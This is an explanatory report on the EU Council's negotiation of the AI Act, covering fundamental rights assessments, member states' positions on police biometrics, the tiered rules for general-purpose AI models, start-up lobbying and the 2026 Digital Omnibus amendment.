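The Council's position contained no duty to assess an AI system's impact on fundamental rights. Spain told the ambassadors that some version of this duty was "absolutely necessary" for an overall deal, and linked it to the bans and the police exceptions. Spain's version covered only public bodies and private companies providing services of general interest. These bodies and companies could skip whatever a data protection assessment already covered, and would send the results to the market surveillance authority on a template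 instead of holding a consultation.

Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, largely follows Spain's design. It adds banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, and requires deployers to plan for complaints. It does not require a six-week consultation or oblige deployers to abandon a system. For live facial recognition, however, police must complete the assessment before use. Spain would have let them complete both the assessment and the registration afterwards in an emergency, but the Act allows this only for the registration.

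### Which governments wanted what

The presidency's notes do not name the governments behind these demands, but Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) named many of them in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. Their study for Investigate Europe, a team of cross-border journalists, drew on more than 100 internal documents from Coreper meetings and interviews with people present at the talks.

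| Subject | Positions in the documents |
|---|---|
| National security | France wanted the exclusion "maintained at all costs" (18 November 2022). Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported it. |
| Offences that justify live identification | France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list. |
| Prisons and borders | Greece wanted them explicitly excluded from any ban. |
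| Wider bans, including emotion recognition | Denmark wanted bans only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar line and criticised extending bans to police. |
| Predictive policing | Spain defended it in October 2023. Ireland, Czechia and Finland opposed a complete ban a month later. |
| Biometric categorisation | France wanted to keep searches for people showing a belief or opinion, for example by a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. |

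The nine governments in the first row represent about 43 percent of the EU's population, enough to block the whole law. This blocking power probably explains the outcome on national security better than French persuasion does. Spain was supposed to be neutral as chair, but its ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool", and the Council of the EU's note of 17 October, which Spain wrote as presidency, used the same phrase. The study names no government that argued for stricter police rules, although France had recorded in 2022 that some did.

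The documents are more reliable than the study's account of the law, which needs checking claim by claim:

- **AI in public spaces is "broadly prohibited".** It is not. Article 5 bans live biometric identification by police, with exceptions. It never covered the camera software France authorised for the Paris Olympics, which the study cites, because French law barred that software from using facial recognition.
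- **Governments gained new powers on 2 February 2025.** The bans started to apply on that date. Police still need a national law before they can use the exceptions.
- **Police can freely target protests on national security grounds.** Article 2(3) exempts only uses that are exclusively for national security, so ordinary public-order policing stays under the Act. The risk is that a government stretches the label.
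- **Private companies share the exemption.** This is correct where they work exclusively on national security. The Act does not authorise what they do, however. It leaves the matter to other law.
- **Live facial recognition is available for 16 crimes.** Annex II does list 16, including environmental crime. The study mentions the "strictly necessary" test but not the four-year threshold.
- **Police are free to sort people by belief or sexual orientation.** Article 5 exempts the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which could be read that way. But recital 30 gives sorting pictures by hair or eye colour as its example, which suggests something much narrower.
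- **Police and border agencies may use emotion recognition, but shops may not use it on customers.** The first half is correct, though such systems are high-risk. The second is wrong, because the ban protects people at work and in education.
- **Predictive policing is lawful with human oversight.** This describes Spain's offer better than the Act. An officer's approval does not rescue a prediction based solely on profiling.
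- **High-risk technology needs a court's authorisation.** Only certain uses of biometric identification need authorisation, and an independent authority can sometimes give it.
- **Companies can decide that their product is not high-risk.** Article 6 does allow this, within the limits described earlier, but it cannot lift a ban in Article 5.

### Do other laws fill the gap?

Governments cited the treaties, which reserve national security to them. They also argued that suspects who could look up police tools in a public database might learn how to avoid them. France told Coreper on 15 November 2023 that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role".

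Fifteen organisations answered these arguments in a letter to the Council on 29 November, the day the ambassadors considered the first half of Spain's mandate. Amnesty International's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) warned that partial bans were "likely to legitimise rather than limit" some of the surveillance practices that most violate people's rights. The signatories wanted a full ban on remote biometric identification in public places and no blanket exemption for national security. They also argued that secret registration would make oversight of the police practically impossible. A statement on police technology that made similar demands had 116 signatories. The objection to secrecy is the hardest to answer, because regulators can use the closed database to check police systems but journalists and defence lawyers cannot.

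Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exceptions would change little, because an exception in the AI Act does not make a practice lawful. National constitutions still protect fundamental rights, and EU case law may also protect them. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when France and Belgium required telecoms companies to retain customer data, even for national security. It also allowed general retention for a limited time in the face of a serious threat. The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" in Article 2(3) looks like an attempt to prevent that reasoning from applying to contractors, and the Court has yet to rule on whether it works.

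Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, objected that oversight usually starts after the violation and that the people affected often cannot complain. Italy is a partial counterexample, because the EU intervened before anyone used the system. In July 2026 it warned Rome that a draft decree on police facial recognition conflicted with the AI Act, according to Magenta's *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The government approved an amended version on 4 August, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) listed the new safeguards: checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, no permanent biometric archive, and deletion of images after seven days. Italy had switched the technology on by 1 October, according to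 McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026). The EU's warning depended on the Act applying, and the Act would not have required a decree if Italy had wanted the cameras exclusively for national security.

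## How did the Council settle the rules for general-purpose AI, and what has it changed since?

The Commission's 2021 proposal based most duties on a system's intended purpose. A hiring tool, for example, is high-risk because someone built or sold it for hiring. A program that transcribes speech, translates and answers questions on any subject has no single purpose. If a company later used it to screen job applicants, the proposal left it unclear who had to meet the requirements. The working party changed its answer to that question under each of the next three presidencies. After ChatGPT came out, governments also had to decide whether to regulate the models that such programs run on.

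### Three presidencies, three answers

Under the Article 52a that Slovenia proposed in November 2021, putting a general-purpose system on the market did not by itself bring the system under the Act. Anyone who gave the system a purpose that the Act covered, or built it into a system with such a purpose, became its provider. Slovenia explained in a recital, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". This rule was simple and suited large developers well. A small firm that turned a language tool into a hiring filter would have had to document training data it had never seen, and the article did not oblige the original developer to help.

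France reversed this near the end of its presidency. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), which France circulated on 13 May for a working party meeting four days later, put duties on the developer. A general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk use would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions, accuracy and cybersecurity. Developers would check their own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years and help companies that built on their systems. Open-source developers would have the same duties.

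A developer was exempt from the rules if it ruled out every high-risk use in its instructions, but it had to do so in good faith, and the exemption did not apply if it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt altogether.

Czechia kept the French structure but delayed the duties until the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems in an implementing act. Governments therefore agreed that developers should have duties while leaving their content to be settled later. Ministers adopted this text, the Council's general approach, in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

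### Spain's tiers

Parliament went further up the supply chain in June 2023. It put duties on "foundation models", the term then in use for general-purpose models, before anyone built them into a product, and it wrote the duties into the law itself. Spain had to combine this with the Council's rules for systems. In Annex II of the Council of the EU's note of 17 October, it described "landing zones", meaning outcomes that both sides might accept, without drafting any articles. The duties came in tiers:

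- **All foundation models.** Developers would document the model and its training, evaluate it with standard tests, inform the companies building on it and let them test it.
- **"Very capable" models.** Outside experts vetted by a new AI Office would try to make the model misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. Developers would also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as mass disinformation, and independent auditors would check their compliance.
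- **General-purpose systems used at scale.** Spain suggested thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. These systems would need outside red-teaming and risk assessment too.

A model would count as very capable if its training used more than a certain number of floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Spain admitted that this was a proxy, because no one had a good method for predicting what a model could do. It did not give a figure, suggesting only that the threshold should match the strongest models expected in 2024 or 2025. A developer could argue that its model did not belong in this tier, and the AI Office could add a model that fell below the threshold. The Office could also suspend a model as a last resort.

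The negotiators made progress on the rules for general-purpose AI at the trilogue of 24 October, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. That progress lasted about two weeks.

### France, Germany and Italy object

The resistance came into the open at the working party's meeting of 9 November, described in Kohn and van Neerven's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023). The next day, Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting because Spain had no clear mandate, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, later said that when he left the room he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

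Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper they circulated on Saturday 18 November. They wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems but leave models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce a model card, a document describing a model's size, intended use, limits and test results, which a governance body could check. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the code over an observation period and failed to correct the problem, the EU could create a penalty system after another impact assessment. The three governments also opposed dividing models into two tiers.

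They gave three main reasons: risk lies in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications; the proposed rules for models were "un-tested"; and Europe needed its own AI companies, which heavy rules would hold back.

The argument about applications is serious, since the whole Act follows that logic. But a company that builds on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so some faults can only be fixed by the model's developer. France had accepted this in its own text of May 2022. The argument about European companies is hard to reconcile with the objection to tiers, because a stricter tier for the largest models would have applied mainly to American developers. The three governments were probably thinking of the models that European companies hoped to train next.

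France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent of the EU's population. They needed only one more government to block the entire law, so Spain could not simply outvote them.

### Who lobbied for this?

Nearly every account features two start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. SAP and Bosch had funded Aleph Alpha, and Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to President Macron, handled its lobbying, according to Fortune (2023). The most detailed account is by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Mistral had 22 employees. It met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding in April 2023, and Macron invited Mistral to dinner with Dust, another French start-up. Dust's founder later wrote that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance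 of the state" announce a policy based on it the next.

Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and it argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications but not models. The non-paper contains the same argument.

American companies lobbied too, though mostly outside the Council. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe, and Google's Sundar Pichai met three commissioners in one day. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, written during the talks, put the figure at 86 percent. These meetings were with the Commission, so they reveal little about how governments in the Council decided.

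There is fairly good circumstantial evidence that the start-ups changed French policy. France had already favoured light rules well before Mistral existed, signing the 2020 non-paper that asked for soft measures. But as Council presidency in 2022 it drafted binding duties for developers, and that same year O, still in government, said "we need more regulation". France reversed its position after Mistral was founded, even though the French text exempted small firms and would probably not have applied to Mistral, which had 22 people.

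*Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a master's thesis (Haziyev, 2025), puts more weight on national traditions, contrasting French strategic autonomy with German legal caution. This may explain the two governments' earlier differences, but by November 2023 they had signed a joint paper.

Some businesses criticised the non-paper. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 firms, had advised governments to regulate foundation models, according to Baracchi Bonvicini (2023). Its members are more likely to build on models than to train them, so rules for model developers would protect them. On 27 November, Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, told the three governments to stop delaying the talks. The same day, six technology industry groups asked for "co-regulation" and objected to extra copyright duties, as Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still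 looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported.

### The mandate of 1 December

The working party was due to discuss foundation models on 21 November (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*) and again two days later (Agence Europe, *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*). By then delegations also had a compromise text from the Commission, which kept the tiers but weakened the rules (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act at risk*, 2023). At a technical meeting on 27 November, Parliament's negotiators said they would accept a code of conduct if the law also contained basic duties for all models and binding rules for the riskiest. Spain replied that it would not go beyond codes of conduct.

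The text Spain sent to the ambassadors the next day went beyond them. The main file for this part of the mandate was document 15695/23, and the proposal on general-purpose AI followed separately in the Council's note of 28 November. Every developer would have to evaluate and document its model, inform downstream companies, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and make the model's output detectable as artificial. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Developers could comply by following an approved code of practice or by other means, and the Commission could fine them for breaking the rules.

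Spain put the systemic-risk threshold at 10^26 operations, with a second trigger of 10,000 business users. It also asked the ambassadors whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. Earlier in November it had proposed abolishing open-source exemptions, according to Mangin's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

The ambassadors had an intense discussion on Friday 1 December. Table.Media reported that France still wanted "regulated self-regulation", while other governments were somewhat more flexible. The ambassadors approved the mandate that day.

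### The final trilogue

Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led the Council's side in the trilogue, which ran from 6 to 8 December and took more than 37 hours. A draft dated the first day, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), already contained most of what was finally agreed on models. It cut the threshold to 10^25 operations and moved model evaluation from the duties of all developers to the systemic-risk tier, where it added adversarial testing. The sharpest disagreement in the closing hours was about policing, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

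Artigas agreed to a threshold of 10^25, which was outside the Council's mandate. A Council of the EU note of 26 January 2024 recorded that this was higher than Parliament had first wanted but lower than the 10^26 the Council had sought. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above 10^25, so the Council's figure would have left the tier empty at first, unless a model qualified in some other way.

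| | General approach, 2022 | Three-country non-paper | Mandate, 1 December 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | None; duties on systems with possible high-risk uses | Model card | Evaluation, documentation, copyright policy, training summary, marking of output | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary |
| Stricter tier | None | Opposed | 10^26 operations; 10,000 business users | Presumed above 10^25; Commission can add others |
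| Open-source models | No exemption | Not mentioned | Exemption under discussion | Exempt from documentation, but not from copyright duties or the stricter tier |
| Enforcement | National authorities | Governance body; no fines at first | Commission, through an AI Office; size of fines left blank | AI Office; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The AI Act keeps more of Slovenia's idea than of the French and Czech one, because its Article 25 rule on turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one also covers general-purpose systems. The Act dropped the rule that general-purpose systems must meet high-risk requirements in advance because someone might use them that way. Their developers now have to give downstream companies the information those companies need to comply.

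The three governments got codes of practice as a route to compliance, and documentation that resembles their model cards, but they did not keep models out of the law or prevent a second tier. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a preprint, credits the open-source exceptions largely to their pressure, and Spain's change of position within a few weeks supports that. The preprint also points to a weakness in the threshold: Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, outperformed the model behind the original ChatGPT but fell below the threshold. Parliament lost its proposed fundamental rights checks on models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

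The copyright duties are modest. Developers must respect rightholders' opt-outs from data mining and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. Under the December draft, the summary could list the main datasets and describe other sources in general terms. A novelist could learn that a model was trained on a certain book archive, but might not learn whether her novel was in the training data.

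### The last hesitations

Belgium took over the presidency in January 2024 and spent the month matching the recitals to the agreed articles. According to Mangin, in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*, several governments used the time to reopen questions about open source and the starting dates, and some wanted a smaller role for the AI Office. On 24 January, before the ambassadors had voted on the Act, the Commission adopted its decision creating the Office.

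Germany gave way first, and its digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced support on 30 January after the liberal FDP dropped its objections. France followed after securing regular updates of the computing threshold and a reference to business secrecy in the recital on copyright, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reported. Italy had also voiced fears, and Austria circulated a statement on data protection. All 27 ambassadors endorsed the text on 2 February. French officials said their position had become favourable "because we have been heard", and offered to host the AI Office.

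The procedure for updating the threshold limited France's gain. The Council had wanted to use implementing acts, but the lawmakers concluded that only delegated acts were legally possible. Governments can therefore veto a new threshold but cannot vote on its content in committee.

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and ministers adopted it on 21 May. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

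### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the first revision of the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as part of a wider effort to cut red tape. The Council chose the Antici Group (Simplification), which handles proposals of this kind, to lead on it rather than WP TELECOM, which had spent years on the original text. WP TELECOM continued to discuss how to implement the existing Act.

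The main issue was that the high-risk rules for the listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were late. The Commission wanted the rules to apply once the standards were ready, with a final deadline. The Council's mandate of March 2026 replaced this with fixed dates, which are easier to plan for.

The first trilogue took place on 26 March, shortly after Parliament confirmed its own mandate. According to a note by the Council of the EU (2026), negotiators had agreed on most of the proposal at technical level by 17 April, and the presidency asked the ambassadors for a revised mandate to settle the rest. The note included a new version of the rules on testing high-risk systems in real conditions, which Spain had negotiated in 2023.

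The April trilogue nevertheless failed over whether the AI Act or each sector's separate safety laws should govern AI in industrial products. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted lighter rules for industrial AI, and Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for Parliament, warned that a complete move to sectoral law would create "twelve separate compliance logics", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

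The two sides reached a deal in May, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk rules will now apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. In 2022 ministers had asked for 36 months before the Act applied, and the period for the listed uses is now 40 months.

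The amendment also bans AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

The Commission wanted the AI Office to supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Governments accepted this except in areas such as policing, border control, the courts and finance, where national authorities stay in charge.
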